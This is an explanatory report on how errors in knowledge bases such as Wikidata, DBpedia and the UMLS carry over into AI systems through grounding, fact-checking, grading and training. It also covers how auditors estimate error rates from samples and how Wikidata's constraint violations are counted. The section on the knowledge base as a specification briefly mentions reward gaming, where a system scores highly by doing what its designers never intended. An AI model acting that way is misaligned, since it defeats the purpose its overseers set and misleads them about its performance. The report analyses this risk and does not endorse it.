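# How errors in curated knowledge bases become errors in the AI systems that rely on them

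## Knowledge bases, terminologies and how AI systems use them

A knowledge base is an organised, machine-readable store of statements about the world. Examples include Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for recording diagnoses and treatments in health records. Volunteers, committees or people who write import programs curate these stores by deciding what goes in, and a reader who doubts a statement can look it up and dispute it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from very large quantities of text and stores what it learns across billions of numerical parameters rather than in a list of statements.

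Developers combine knowledge bases with AI models because each has something the other lacks. They may give a model statements from a knowledge base, or compare the model's answers with the knowledge base and use the results to score or train it. The knowledge base is then treated as correct, so its errors can become errors in the AI system.

### One claim as a triple

Take the claim that warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, interacts with aspirin. (Taking both raises the risk of bleeding.) A knowledge base can store the claim as a triple, which is one statement made of a subject, a relation and an object:

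(warfarin, interacts with, aspirin)

A knowledge base whose statements link entities by named relations in this way is a knowledge graph. Much of a statement's meaning depends on the name of the relation. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "indication" and "contraindication" as examples. The first links a drug to a condition it treats, the second to a condition in which doctors should avoid it. A triple that uses one in place of the other still looks normal.

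A bare triple also leaves out details such as the dose at which the interaction matters and who reported it. Wikidata lets editors add some of this information to a statement through qualifiers (such as the date of a population figure), references, and a rank that can mark a value as known to contain errors. A program that reads only the triples misses this information, including any error warning.

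Most knowledge bases also arrange concepts from narrow to broad. An is-a relation means that every instance of one concept is also an instance of a broader one. For example, warfarin is an anticoagulant, and aspirin is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). A program can use these links to derive statements that nobody entered. Suppose a knowledge base has ten anticoagulants, twenty NSAIDs and one rule that every anticoagulant interacts with every NSAID. The program can derive 200 interactions, including the one between warfarin and aspirin. But if an editor mistakenly files an unrelated drug under NSAIDs, the program derives ten false interactions from that one link, and if someone removes aspirin from the class, the program no longer derives ten true ones.

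The schema of a knowledge base consists of its classes, relations and rules, and is distinct from the individual facts. For example, the schema specifies that "interacts with" holds between two drugs and in both directions, while "warfarin interacts with aspirin" is a fact. The documentation of YAGO (2020), a general-purpose knowledge base, gives two other examples of schema information: the relation "birthPlace" can hold between a person and a place, and cities are a subclass of populated places.

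Constraints are rules that statements should obey. A constraint on "interacts with" would catch the triple (warfarin, interacts with, Paris), because Paris is not a drug. It would not catch a triple that pairs warfarin with a drug it does not interact with. Most important false statements are well formed, so a knowledge base can satisfy all its constraints and still contain them.

### Five resources

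**Wikidata.** The Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikidata, and the foundation's German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, does most of the development. Anyone can edit it, and bots import large batches of entries from other databases. A statement that violates a constraint triggers an alert but can stay. Wikidata held more than 123 million entries in October 2026, though this count somewhat overstates how much general knowledge it contains. According to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, about a third of its items have always been records of scholarly articles, which are now in a separate graph.

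**DBpedia.** Programs build DBpedia by extracting structured data from Wikipedia, so a mistake can come from the article or from the extraction. OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025) reports 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities, down from 42.1 million entities in the December 2022 release.

**YAGO.** A team at Télécom Paris builds YAGO by cleaning up Wikidata. In *YAGO 4.5*, Suchanek, Chen and colleagues (2023) blame collaborative editing for Wikidata's "convoluted schema". To fix this, they put hand-defined classes at the top, keep a selection of Wikidata's classes below them, and enforce constraints. The current version, YAGO 4.6, has 39 million entities and 167 million facts. The team released it in July 2026 with logs of the Wikidata statements they left out.

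**SNOMED CT** is a terminology, a controlled vocabulary of concepts with codes, names and a hierarchy. For instance, one code stands for the substance ethanol, whichever name a clinician prefers. SNOMED International maintains the vocabulary and has 54 members, all government agencies or government-endorsed bodies, according to its *Members* page. Content comes from partners, such as the US health provider Kaiser Permanente and the rare-disease database Orphanet, and from individual requests, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026). The vocabulary contains several hundred thousand concepts and changes monthly. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) distributes it, and NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* page lists the November 2026 version as current.

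The **Unified Medical Language System (UMLS)**, also from the NLM, combines existing medical vocabularies and groups names that mean the same thing under one concept. The 2026AA release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies (NLM, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026). SNOMED CT is one of those sources.

These five resources are not fully independent. YAGO takes its facts from Wikidata, DBpedia draws on Wikipedia, and the UMLS includes content from SNOMED CT. When two of them agree, it may only be because one copied the other.

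### What a missing statement means

No knowledge base is complete, so any program that consults one needs a rule for handling statements that the knowledge base neither contains nor implies. The open-world assumption treats these statements as unknown, while the closed-world assumption treats them as false.

Suppose a knowledge base lacks the triple linking warfarin to aspirin, and no rule supplies it. A language model writes that the two drugs interact. A developer has attached a checker, a program that compares the model's claims with the knowledge base and accepts them, rejects them or declines to judge. Under the open-world assumption, the checker declines because it finds nothing that supports or contradicts the claim. If the developer has set it to treat missing facts as false, it rejects the claim, and this rejection of a true claim is called a false rejection.

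If the model instead writes that warfarin and aspirin do not interact, the open-world checker again declines to judge the claim. The other checker finds no recorded interaction and passes the claim. This false acceptance is much worse for a patient than the checker's earlier mistake. The knowledge base is the same in both cases and contains no false statement about either drug.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) write that the deduction a trustworthy system needs includes distinguishing between being unable to conclude something and being able to conclude that it is false. Treating absence as falsehood is right when a list is complete and current. SNOMED International knows who its members are, for example, so a country missing from such a list of them is not a member. Nobody has a complete list of drug interactions, so an interaction missing from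 a knowledge base may still exist.

The drawback of the open-world assumption depends on coverage, the share of relevant claims that the knowledge base has information about. When coverage is low, a checker that follows the assumption will decline to judge most claims, so it makes few mistakes but is not much use.

Real systems can mix the two rules. Zhou and colleagues built FAITH, which checks medical claims against the UMLS. If FAITH cannot match a drug or disease in a claim to a UMLS concept, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. If it matches both terms but finds no direct link between them, it looks for the shortest path through other concepts, and a longer path generally gives a lower score. A missing triple can therefore lower the model's score even when the claim is true.

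### The knowledge base as specification

A specification is the standard by which a system's output is produced, judged or rewarded, and it may differ from what the system's designers want. AI safety researchers know this problem mostly from reward functions, where a system can earn a high score by doing something its designers never intended. A knowledge base can cause a less obvious version of the same problem, because a system can meet the standard by repeating a wrong statement, without exploiting anything.

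What the designers of a medical chatbot want, what its knowledge base contains and what the chatbot does can all differ. The designers want it to warn patients about real drug interactions, but the knowledge base contains only what its editors have entered so far. If the warfarin–aspirin triple is missing and the chatbot reports no interaction, it has followed its specification but not done what its designers want. If it warns the patient anyway, because it learned about the danger from medical texts, it does what they want but departs from the specification, and a test that compares answers with the knowledge base would mark the warning as unsupported or wrong.

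That kind of test measures only whether the system and the knowledge base agree, so it cannot detect an error they share. Detecting shared errors requires comparing the knowledge base with the world. A systematic search for a knowledge base's errors, or an estimate of their rate, is called an audit. People usually want an audit to measure accuracy, the share of statements that are true. The error rate is one minus accuracy. Accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the data, because a statement that was once true or accepted may stop being so. This is called staleness.

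### Four uses

In grounding, a program retrieves facts relevant to a user's question from a knowledge base and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. Since October 2025, Wikidata has had a search service that takes plain-language queries and supports a common protocol for connecting AI models to outside data. OpenLink Software, which publishes and hosts DBpedia releases, promotes DBpedia for grounding and for helping AI systems identify which "Mercury" or "Jaguar" a text refers to. An error in a retrieved statement can go straight into an answer, but a correction to the knowledge base can take effect at the next lookup.

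A knowledge base can also be used to check a model's answer after it is generated. In FAITH, the language model GPT-4o breaks a response into triples. The program then matches each triple's subject and object to UMLS concepts and scores the claim from −1 to 1 based on the path between them. Negative scores suggest that the claim contradicts established medical knowledge. Developers can withhold anything that scores below a chosen threshold. Zhou and colleagues, who favour the method overall, concede that its reliability "places high demands" on the quality of the knowledge graph.

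*Grading.* The same scores, averaged over many answers, can rank models. Zhou and colleagues ran five language models on four sets of medical questions, and FAITH scores distinguished all five, while several older measures could not. Other grading methods use a fixed benchmark whose questions and answer key come from a knowledge base. A wrong entry can then harm users only indirectly, by lowering the score of a model that gave the right answer, which may lead someone to choose a worse model.

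Developers can train a model on text made from a knowledge base's statements, or reward it during training for answers that match the knowledge base. An error in the knowledge base then ends up in the model's parameters. Correcting the original statement afterwards does not correct the model, so someone has to retrain or edit it.

### Why people want this

People wanted a store of explicit knowledge before language models existed. Doug Lenat spent about four decades building Cyc, a system in which people write down common sense by hand as logical rules that a program can reason with. By 2023 it had taken some 2,000 person-years and held tens of millions of assertions, each checked by a person. Rules can save a great deal of labour. Recording separately that moose are not mice, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of a hundred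 million statements. The Cyc team instead linked the system to the standard biological classification and added one rule.

Lenat wrote the 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. They argue that training makes models plausible without making them correct, and give the example of a chatbot that supported a medical answer with a journal article that did not exist. They propose using a system like Cyc to reject such inventions and to generate millions or billions of common-sense statements as training data. With better language understanding, it might also filter falsehoods out of training text. It could supply explanations too, since Cyc records every step in an argument and the origin of every fact. Models have improved a lot since the early 2023 chatbots in their examples, so the examples have aged less well than the argument about explanation and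 provenance.

Two details make the paper harder to use as an argument for Wikidata or the UMLS. First, Lenat and Marcus regard knowledge graphs as far too limited, a "baby-talk" language that cannot express who believes what, or rules with exceptions. Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Second, Cyc looks up most of the specific facts it uses on the internet or in outside databases, so its conclusions about particular people, places or drugs can be no better than those sources. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which takes up the same programme, points out that Cyc is also closed to most people who might want to build on it.

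In February 2026, Vinay Chaudhri, who has built knowledge-based AI systems for 30 years, called for a public database of formal knowledge in Undark's *How to Solve AI’s ‘Jagged Intelligence’ Problem*. It would cover everything from loading a dishwasher to the tax code. Developers and AI agents would consult it on demand, and generative AI would help people build it. Chaudhri grants that earlier attempts were inconclusive. People could examine and control such a database directly, which they cannot do with a model's parameters, so regulators could verify a model's knowledge and users could have a mathematical guarantee against idiotic mistakes. Any such guarantee would cover reasoning that departs from the database's rules, but not mistakes in the rules themselves.

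## How many facts are wrong, and how the rate is estimated

Large knowledge bases contain too many statements to check by hand. Researchers who study audits often assume that verifying one fact takes 25 seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 4,600 working years to check the 1.32 billion triples in DBpedia's 2025 release. Auditors instead ask people to judge a sample, and estimate the accuracy of the whole from it. A couple of hundred facts can be enough. Even so, published error rates are scarce, and most of those below describe versions that are at least ten years old.

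### DBpedia

*User-driven quality evaluation of DBpedia* (Zaveri, Kontokostas and colleagues, 2013) estimated that about 12% of DBpedia's triples were wrong, a figure that later papers quote. It came from a contest in which 58 people experienced with this kind of data searched DBpedia entries for faulty triples. *Detecting Linked Data Quality Issues via Crowdsourcing* (Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues, 2016) reports that the contest used DBpedia version 3.9 and found 2,928 distinct faulty triples in 521 entries.

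The 2,928 faulty triples had several kinds of errors. Only 550 had an incorrect or incomplete object, such as one that gave Rodrigo Salinas's birthplace as Puebla F.C., a football club. Another 363 had the wrong datatype or language tag (one listed "Vicks" as the German name of a brand that is called "Wick" in Germany), and 596 had bad links to other sites. The contest's categories also included irrelevant information and inconsistent representation. A chatbot that retrieves the Salinas triple will give a wrong answer, while a bad link may do no harm. If incorrect or incomplete objects make up the same share of the 12%, they affected a little over 2% of DBpedia's triples.

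The 12% is rough for other reasons too. The 2,928 triples are only 9% of the 33,404 the contestants inspected, perhaps because the larger number counts some triples more than once. The prize went to whoever evaluated the most entries, which rewarded speed over care. Acosta and colleagues later paid online workers to check the contestants' verdicts. For two of the three kinds of error they studied, this raised the share of correct verdicts from a much lower level to around 90%, so a fair number of the original verdicts must have been wrong.

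Yao and Barbosa (2021), in *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs*, studied only triples that assign an entity to a class, such as one that wrongly classified Canada as a musical artist. They estimated that 27.2% (±3.6 percentage points) of these assignments in the 2016-10 release were wrong at the coarsest level. Among four narrower classes they also examined, the error rate was below 15% for Mayor and Governor but 73% for ProgrammingLanguage.

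The 27% may not be the rate for a typical DBpedia entity. Its margin of error fits a sample of about 600, which suggests that it comes from Yao and Barbosa's hand-labelled test set of that size. They also had a dataset that capped each class at 10,000 entities. If the test set followed the same design, small classes count for much more in the estimate than they do in DBpedia. Some verdicts are also debatable, because DBpedia has overlapping classes and ambiguous class names without formal definitions.

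A third figure comes from a sample used to test audit methods in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025). It contains 9,344 facts about 2,936 entities from the 2015-10 release, on subjects from sport to science. At least three laypeople judged each fact as correct or incorrect, and their votes counted for more if they did better on a separate set of expert-supervised facts. The accuracy was 0.85, so 15% of the facts were wrong.

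### NELL and YAGO

NELL is a knowledge graph that a program built by extracting facts from web pages, with much less human curation than the resources in the previous section. In *KGEval*, Ojha and Talukdar (2016) had crowd workers judge 1,860 of its facts about athletes, teams, stadiums and other sports topics. The workers judged 91.34% of them correct, which leaves about 160 errors. The sample covers 18 relations, all about sport, so it does not show how accurate NELL is on other subjects.

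Ojha and Talukdar did the same with 1,386 facts from YAGO2 about people, organisations, countries and films. About 11 were wrong, which gives an accuracy of 99.20%. This was an outside audit of an old version. YAGO's team now builds it from Wikidata, so the result is weak evidence about YAGO 4.6.

### Biological knowledge bases

The Gene Ontology is a set of terms for describing what genes and their products do. Curators attach these terms to genetic and protein sequences, and each attachment is called an annotation. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated that 28–30% of the curated annotations in a March 2006 release were wrong, using a method that did not require anyone to judge individual annotations.

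They started from pairs of similar sequences, which should have many terms in common. For each pair, they calculated the share of one sequence's terms that the other also had. Then they deliberately corrupted between 2% and 40% of the annotations and measured how quickly this share fell. Finally, they estimated how high the share would be if there were no errors at all, and followed the line backwards to that point. In one run, the share was 0.760 before they added any errors, it fell by 0.710 points for every point of added error, and their estimate for error-free data was 0.882:

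(0.882 − 0.760) / 0.710 ≈ 0.17

This gives an error rate of 17%. The estimate depends on the error-free value, which nobody can observe. Jones and colleagues estimated that value in two ways. The first assumes that any two sequences that share at least one term would have matched completely without errors. The second assumes that annotations from UniProt, a respected protein database, contain no errors. For annotations that curators made without relying on sequence similarity, the two assumptions gave average error rates of 18% and 13%. For annotations that curators inferred from similar sequences, both gave 49%.

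That 49% is probably too high even if the assumptions hold. Some of the added errors fall on annotations that are already wrong, where they do no further damage, so the share drops more slowly than it should. If the true error rate is e, the method returns roughly e / (1 − e), so a true rate of one third would come out as about 50%. Jones and colleagues also used a broad definition of error that included missing terms and terms that were slightly too general or too specific.

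The gap between the two groups of annotations is more convincing than either number, because a known mechanism explains it. A curator who copies a term from a similar sequence also copies any mistake in it, and other curators may then copy the mistake again. Jones and colleagues describe a case in which proteins were wrongly labelled as the enzyme IMP dehydrogenase in one database, and the error spread to Swiss-Prot/TrEMBL, GenBank and RefSeq. They considered 28–30% fairly low. An earlier study had put the error rate of UniProt/Swiss-Prot annotations at 33–43%, though estimates for the names of bacterial genes and proteins were only 6.8–8%.

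A much newer biomedical study, *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026), measured the accuracy of links into knowledge bases rather than the facts inside them. It audited GutBrainIE, a collection of research abstracts in which a program had linked terms to the UMLS and other vocabularies. Experts checked 2,749 of the 11,184 links and counted a link as wrong if a more specific concept was available. The estimated accuracy was 0.915, plus or minus 0.047. That margin is wide for so many checks, since a simple random sample of about 135 links would have given the same one. A system that consults the UMLS through links like these can retrieve the wrong facts even if every fact in the UMLS is true.

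### Why a ranking would mislead

The error rates, lowest for YAGO2 and highest for the Gene Ontology, are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Crowd workers judged whether YAGO2's facts about films and countries were true. Zaveri's contestants also marked faulty links, and Jones and colleagues counted a missing term as an error. With a broader definition of error and stricter judges, YAGO2 might have had a higher error rate than DBpedia. The samples also differ, since one contains only sports facts and another only class assignments. None of the figures is for Wikidata, and the Gene Ontology estimate is twenty years old.

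FactBench, a set of true and false facts for testing fact-checking programs, often appears in the same papers, but its errors are deliberate. Marchesin and Silvello list its accuracy as 0.54, while Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, list it as 0.28, because each team decided how many false facts to include. The 2026 team also made three versions of YAGO 4.5, with accuracies of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, by swapping entities in a chosen share of the triples. Such data can show whether an audit method works, but it doesn't show how often DBpedia or YAGO is wrong. For real errors, the 2026 paper still relies on the NELL and DBpedia samples described above.

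### Choosing the facts to check

Let μ be the true accuracy of the knowledge base. In a simple random sample, every triple has the same chance of being selected, and the estimate of μ is the share of sampled triples that are correct. If 167 out of 196 are correct, the estimate is 0.852.

The auditor has to decide how far from the truth this estimate may be. With n sampled facts, about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/n) of the true accuracy. Setting this equal to the chosen margin of error, ε, and solving for n gives

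n = 1.96² × μ(1 − μ) / ε²

For an accuracy of 0.85 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 facts. The auditor does not know the accuracy μ in advance, so this is a planning figure based on a guess. The size of the knowledge base does not appear in the formula, so a random sample of 196 facts is as informative about a billion triples as about a hundred thousand. Greater precision costs more money because the auditor must check more facts, 784 for a margin of 2.5 points and about 4,900 for a margin of 1 point.

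Researchers usually estimate the time for an audit in two parts. A judge needs about 45 seconds to work out which person, place or thing an entity is, and another 25 seconds to verify a fact about it. If the 196 facts are all about different entities, the audit takes 196 × (45 + 25) seconds, or about 3.8 hours. Obscure or technical facts would surely take longer to verify. Marchesin and colleagues price expert judgement at $5.71 per fact for each expert, with three experts judging every fact, which comes to about $3,360 for this sample. That is small compared with the cost of building most AI products, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the shortage of recent figures.

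A judge can check facts faster when they are about the same entity, because the entity only has to be identified once. Checking three facts takes about 2 minutes if they share an entity and about 3.5 minutes if each is about a different one. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) presented a sampling framework designed to reduce checking time, and later researchers have adopted its two-stage weighted cluster sampling. A cluster is the set of all facts with the same subject. The auditor first picks clusters at random, with each cluster's chance proportional to its size, and then picks a few facts at random from each, usually three to five. If a cluster has fewer facts than the auditor wants to pick, the judge checks them all.

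The estimate is the average of the accuracies found in the chosen clusters. It is unbiased because the first stage picks clusters with probability proportional to their size. For example, a knowledge base with nine true facts about Paris and one false fact about Lyon has an accuracy of 0.9. The auditor picks Paris nine times out of ten and finds an accuracy of 1, and picks Lyon one time in ten and finds 0, so the estimate averages 0.9. If both cities were equally likely to be picked, it would average 0.5.

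The drawback is that facts about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together. If an import program has confused two people with the same name, for example, most of the facts in the entry may be wrong, and the third one tells the auditor little that the first did not. Cluster samples therefore usually need more facts. Marchesin and Silvello simulated 1,000 audits for each of several samples, with a margin of 5 points and the kind of interval that the next part explains. The averages were:

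| Sample | Accuracy | Simple random sampling | Two-stage cluster sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO2 | 0.99 | 32 facts, 0.60 hours | 31 facts, 0.41 hours |
| NELL (sport) | 0.91 | 96 facts, 1.76 hours | 112 facts, 1.40 hours |
| DBpedia | 0.85 | 182 facts, 3.45 hours | 222 facts, 2.55 hours |

For DBpedia, cluster sampling required people to check 40 more facts but took about a quarter less time. Marchesin and colleagues saved further time by using language models to group the clusters before sampling, while people still judged the sampled facts.

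### From a sample to a range

An estimate of 0.852 is of little use without a range around it. The textbook method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, calculated using the sample's accuracy in place of the unknown μ. It is unreliable when accuracy is close to 1, as it should be in a good knowledge base. If an auditor checks 30 facts from NELL and all are correct, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 and the auditor stops, apparently certain that NELL contains no errors. This happened in 7% of Marchesin and Silvello's simulated audits of the NELL sample, where about 9% of the facts are wrong. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, also advise against the Wald interval and recommend an exact calculation.

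Marchesin and Silvello use Bayesian statistics. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of μ, and updates it with the results of the sample. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the judges find c correct facts and w wrong ones, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

Beta(a + c, b + w)

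An auditor with no initial opinion might choose a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the auditor finds 167 correct facts and 29 wrong ones, the posterior is Beta(168, 30).

The auditor then finds the highest-density credible interval, which is the shortest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Every value inside it is more probable than any value outside it. For Beta(168, 30), it runs from about 0.798 to 0.897. Given the prior and the sample, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies in this range. A conventional confidence interval does not support that statement, because its 95% describes how often the method would produce a range containing the true accuracy over many repeated audits. For a cluster sample, the auditor first has to adjust the calculation for the overlap between facts about the same entity.

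In practice, auditors sample facts in small batches instead of fixing the sample size in advance. After people judge each batch, the auditors recalculate the interval from all the judgements so far, and they stop once half its width is no more than the chosen margin. In the example, half the width is just under 0.05, so the audit can end at 196 facts.

This rule lets an auditor stop early if the first facts happen to be mostly correct, which probably makes accuracy estimates slightly too high. In simulations by Marchesin and colleagues, the average estimate was 0.87 for the DBpedia sample and 0.92 for NELL, compared with true accuracies of 0.85 and 0.91.

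The prior also matters when the sample is small. For the 30 correct NELL facts, Beta(1, 1) gives a credible interval from about 0.91 to 1, which reflects the uncertainty much better than the Wald interval and barely includes the true accuracy. With Beta(1/3, 1/3), another standard choice for someone with no prior opinion, the interval starts at about 0.95 and misses the true accuracy. Marchesin and Silvello's algorithm tries three priors and keeps whichever gives the narrowest interval, so here it would choose Beta(1/3, 1/3). An auditor who finds no errors in 30 facts should therefore check more.

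Auditors who only need to know whether a knowledge base is good enough can use acceptance sampling, which Klie and colleagues borrow from manufacturing. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, inspects a sample, and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than a set number of errors. Klie and colleagues found that this can require up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, but it doesn't produce an estimate of that rate.

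None of these methods corrects for mistakes by the judges. Suppose a knowledge base is 99% accurate and its judges wrongly reject 2% of true facts. Its measured error rate will be about 3%, three times the real one, and a larger sample will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Very low error rates are therefore hard to measure even with unlimited time.

### What one figure hides

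An overall error rate is less useful when errors are spread unevenly, as they usually are. Suppose 73% of a relation's facts are wrong, as with ProgrammingLanguage in DBpedia, and the relation makes up 2% of a knowledge base. It would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. A sample of 196 facts would include about four from this relation, too few to estimate its error rate reliably.

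Ojha and Talukdar argue that auditors should report accuracy for each relation, partly because a question-answering system could then choose the most reliable source for each subject. With ordinary sampling, covering 18 relations, the number in the NELL sample, at 196 facts each would mean checking 3,528 facts, which would take about 68 hours.

Their KGEval method saves effort by using rules to infer some verdicts from others. If a judge confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, it follows that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. If a judge rejects the claim that the Taj Mahal is a state, the claim that Detroit is a city in the state of Taj Mahal must also be false. In their illustration, three judgements settle all eight facts. But errors from a mistaken judgement or a bad rule spread to other verdicts. Marchesin and colleagues criticise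 KGEval for this and for coping poorly with large knowledge graphs.

Errors can also share an origin. *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations* (2007) used machine learning to look for mistakes in Gene Ontology annotations. The scientists responsible for the data replied that the errors came from a very small part of one analysis in 2001–2002, and that they had since corrected them. An auditor who records where each faulty fact came from, and not just the overall error rate, may be able to find many more like it.

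An AI system's reliability depends on the error rate among the facts it uses. A chatbot relying on the 2016 DBpedia would have encountered far more wrong class assignments when answering questions about programming languages than when answering questions about mayors. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) applies this idea to an audit of DBpedia, giving priority to the facts most useful for later applications. The DBpedia sample with an accuracy of 0.85 appears to come from that work. If so, the figure may describe DBpedia's more useful facts better than DBpedia as a whole.

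## Broken rules and contradictions in Wikidata and DBpedia

Human judges can audit only a sample of the facts in a knowledge base, but a program can test every statement against the knowledge base's constraints. These tests find many suspect statements with little effort, though some of the statements turn out to be true.

### From a rule to a list of violations

Wikidata's editors attach constraints to its relations, which they call properties. The property "FIFA player ID", for example, records the number that football's world governing body gives a player. One of its constraints requires anyone with this ID to have footballer, futsal player, beach soccer player or football manager as an occupation. *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, by Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, uses this constraint as its main example.

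Wikidata stores the constraint as a statement about the property itself. The statement gives the type of constraint, "item requires statement", and its qualifiers give the required property (occupation) and the four permitted values. In March 2022, Lionel Messi's entry met the constraint. The entry for Thiago Neves, a Brazilian footballer, violated it because its only listed occupation was Sport Club do Recife, a football club. Someone had apparently entered his employer instead of his job.

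To find every such entry, a program runs a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching this kind of data. A simplified version looks like this:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P1469 ?id .                    # has a FIFA player ID
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?person wdt:P106 ?job .                  # has an occupation
    VALUES ?job { wd:Q937857 wd:Q18515558
                  wd:Q21057452 wd:Q628099 }  # from the list of four
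  }
}
```

The query finds everyone who violates the constraint by having a FIFA player ID but none of the four occupations. The full query by Ferranti and colleagues takes the required property and permitted values from the constraint's definition, so it also works for other properties with this type of constraint. It leaves out items that editors have marked as exceptions.

In January 2023, their queries found 192 violations for FIFA player ID, the same number as Wikidata's own report. In May 2022, Ferranti, Polleres and colleagues had found eight (*Formalizing Property Constraints in Wikidata*, 2022). Such a steep rise in eight months probably came from a bulk import or a new rule rather than 184 separate mistakes.

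### Why SHACL was not enough

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, recommends a different language for constraints, called the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). A SHACL "shape" consists of a target and the conditions it must meet. For the football rule, the target is every item with a FIFA player ID, and the condition is that each item has at least one occupation from the list. A program called a validator then reports which items don't meet the condition.

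Ferranti and colleagues tried to translate the 32 types of constraint that Wikidata had at the time into SHACL, but SHACL's core language could fully express only 26. One of the other six limits the difference between two values, for example to flag anyone recorded as dying more than 150 years after their birth. Core SHACL can't express this limit because it can compare two dates but can't subtract one from the other.

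Another difficult type of rule allows only one value for a property, such as one capital for a country. The United States has two capitals in Wikidata, New York City from 1785 and Washington, D.C. from 1800, and the rule permits this because the start dates differ. Checking the rule requires comparing the dates on two separate statements, which core SHACL cannot express. A third type lists the qualifiers that editors may use with a property. The only way Ferranti and colleagues found to write this in SHACL was to list every other qualifier in Wikidata.

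SHACL has an extension that allows SPARQL queries inside shapes, but few validators support it. Wikidata also had more than 72,000 individual constraints, each of which would need its own shape, and Ferranti and colleagues knew of no validator that could test them all on the whole graph. A single SPARQL query can cover every property with a given type of constraint, so they wrote queries for all 32 types. But when they tested heavily violated properties on Wikidata's public query service, they had to skip 37 because of timeouts before they had results for 25.

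They also had to decide what some of the rules meant, since Wikidata defines them in ordinary prose and the code behind its violation reports is not public. For example, a place should have a single best figure for its male population, but it may list several if editors mark one as preferred. Wikidata's report listed 5,073 items as violating this rule, but 4,841 of them had a preferred figure and so complied with the rule as written.

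### How many violations there are

Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, used three indicators of low quality, the first of which was the removal of statements. They compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata from October 2014 to January 2021 and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored. Many of these were not false. More than a quarter involved duplicate entries that editors had merged, and editors replaced 61.5% of the removed dates with the same date in a different format. Shenoy and colleagues therefore treated a removal as a sign of low quality only if editors had not replaced the statement or had replaced it with something notably different.

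Their second indicator was deprecation, where editors keep a statement but mark it as superseded or mistaken, such as the claim that Pluto is a planet. Of the 10 million deprecated statements, about 90% used five properties, four of which were astronomical measurements such as a star's parallax, so the total is a poor guide to the rest of Wikidata. Editors in other fields may delete old values instead of deprecating them.

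The third indicator was constraint violations. Shenoy and colleagues tested five types of constraint on a copy of Wikidata with 1.15 billion statements, and their counts add up to about 9.7 million violations. The rate depended on how strict editors meant the rule to be. For type constraints, which limit the kinds of thing that can have a property, statements broke the rule 0.08% of the time if it was mandatory, 0.76% if it was normal and 20% if it was only a suggestion.

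Of the removed statements that were subject to a mandatory type constraint, a third had broken it, compared with 0.08% of statements still in Wikidata. Statements that break a strict rule are therefore much more likely to be removed. But this is only weak evidence that the removed statements were false, because editors can use violation reports to choose what to remove.

More recent counts come from Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, who compared copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. Across 13 types of constraint, the total rose from about 21 million violations to 193 million. These are some of the largest changes:

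| Constraint | What it requires | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | Only one value, such as one date of birth | 2.8 million | 95 million |
| Type | The item is of a permitted kind | 3.1 million | 34.3 million |
| Value type | The value is of a permitted kind | 0.6 million | 27.6 million |
| Item requires statement | The item also has some other statement | 5.4 million | 16.7 million |
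| Symmetric | If A is married to B, B is married to A | 3.7 million | 0.25 million |

This does not mean that Wikidata had nine times as many errors. Ferranti and colleagues counted every query match, and the single-value query matches pairs of different values. An item with ten values where the rule allows one can therefore count as 90 violations. Editors also kept adding rules, which caused most of the new violations. After 2019, for example, they began to require a language for each official website and certain other web links. This produced more than 1.8 million violations, though the links were no worse than before.

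### Confusing a class with its members

Wikidata builds its hierarchy with two kinds of link. "Instance of" connects a thing to its class, and "subclass of", Wikidata's version of the is-a relation, connects a class to a broader one. In an example from *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024), "scientist" is both an instance of profession and a subclass of person. Marie Curie is an instance of scientist, so she is a person, but a program that treats the two links alike would wrongly conclude that she is also a profession.

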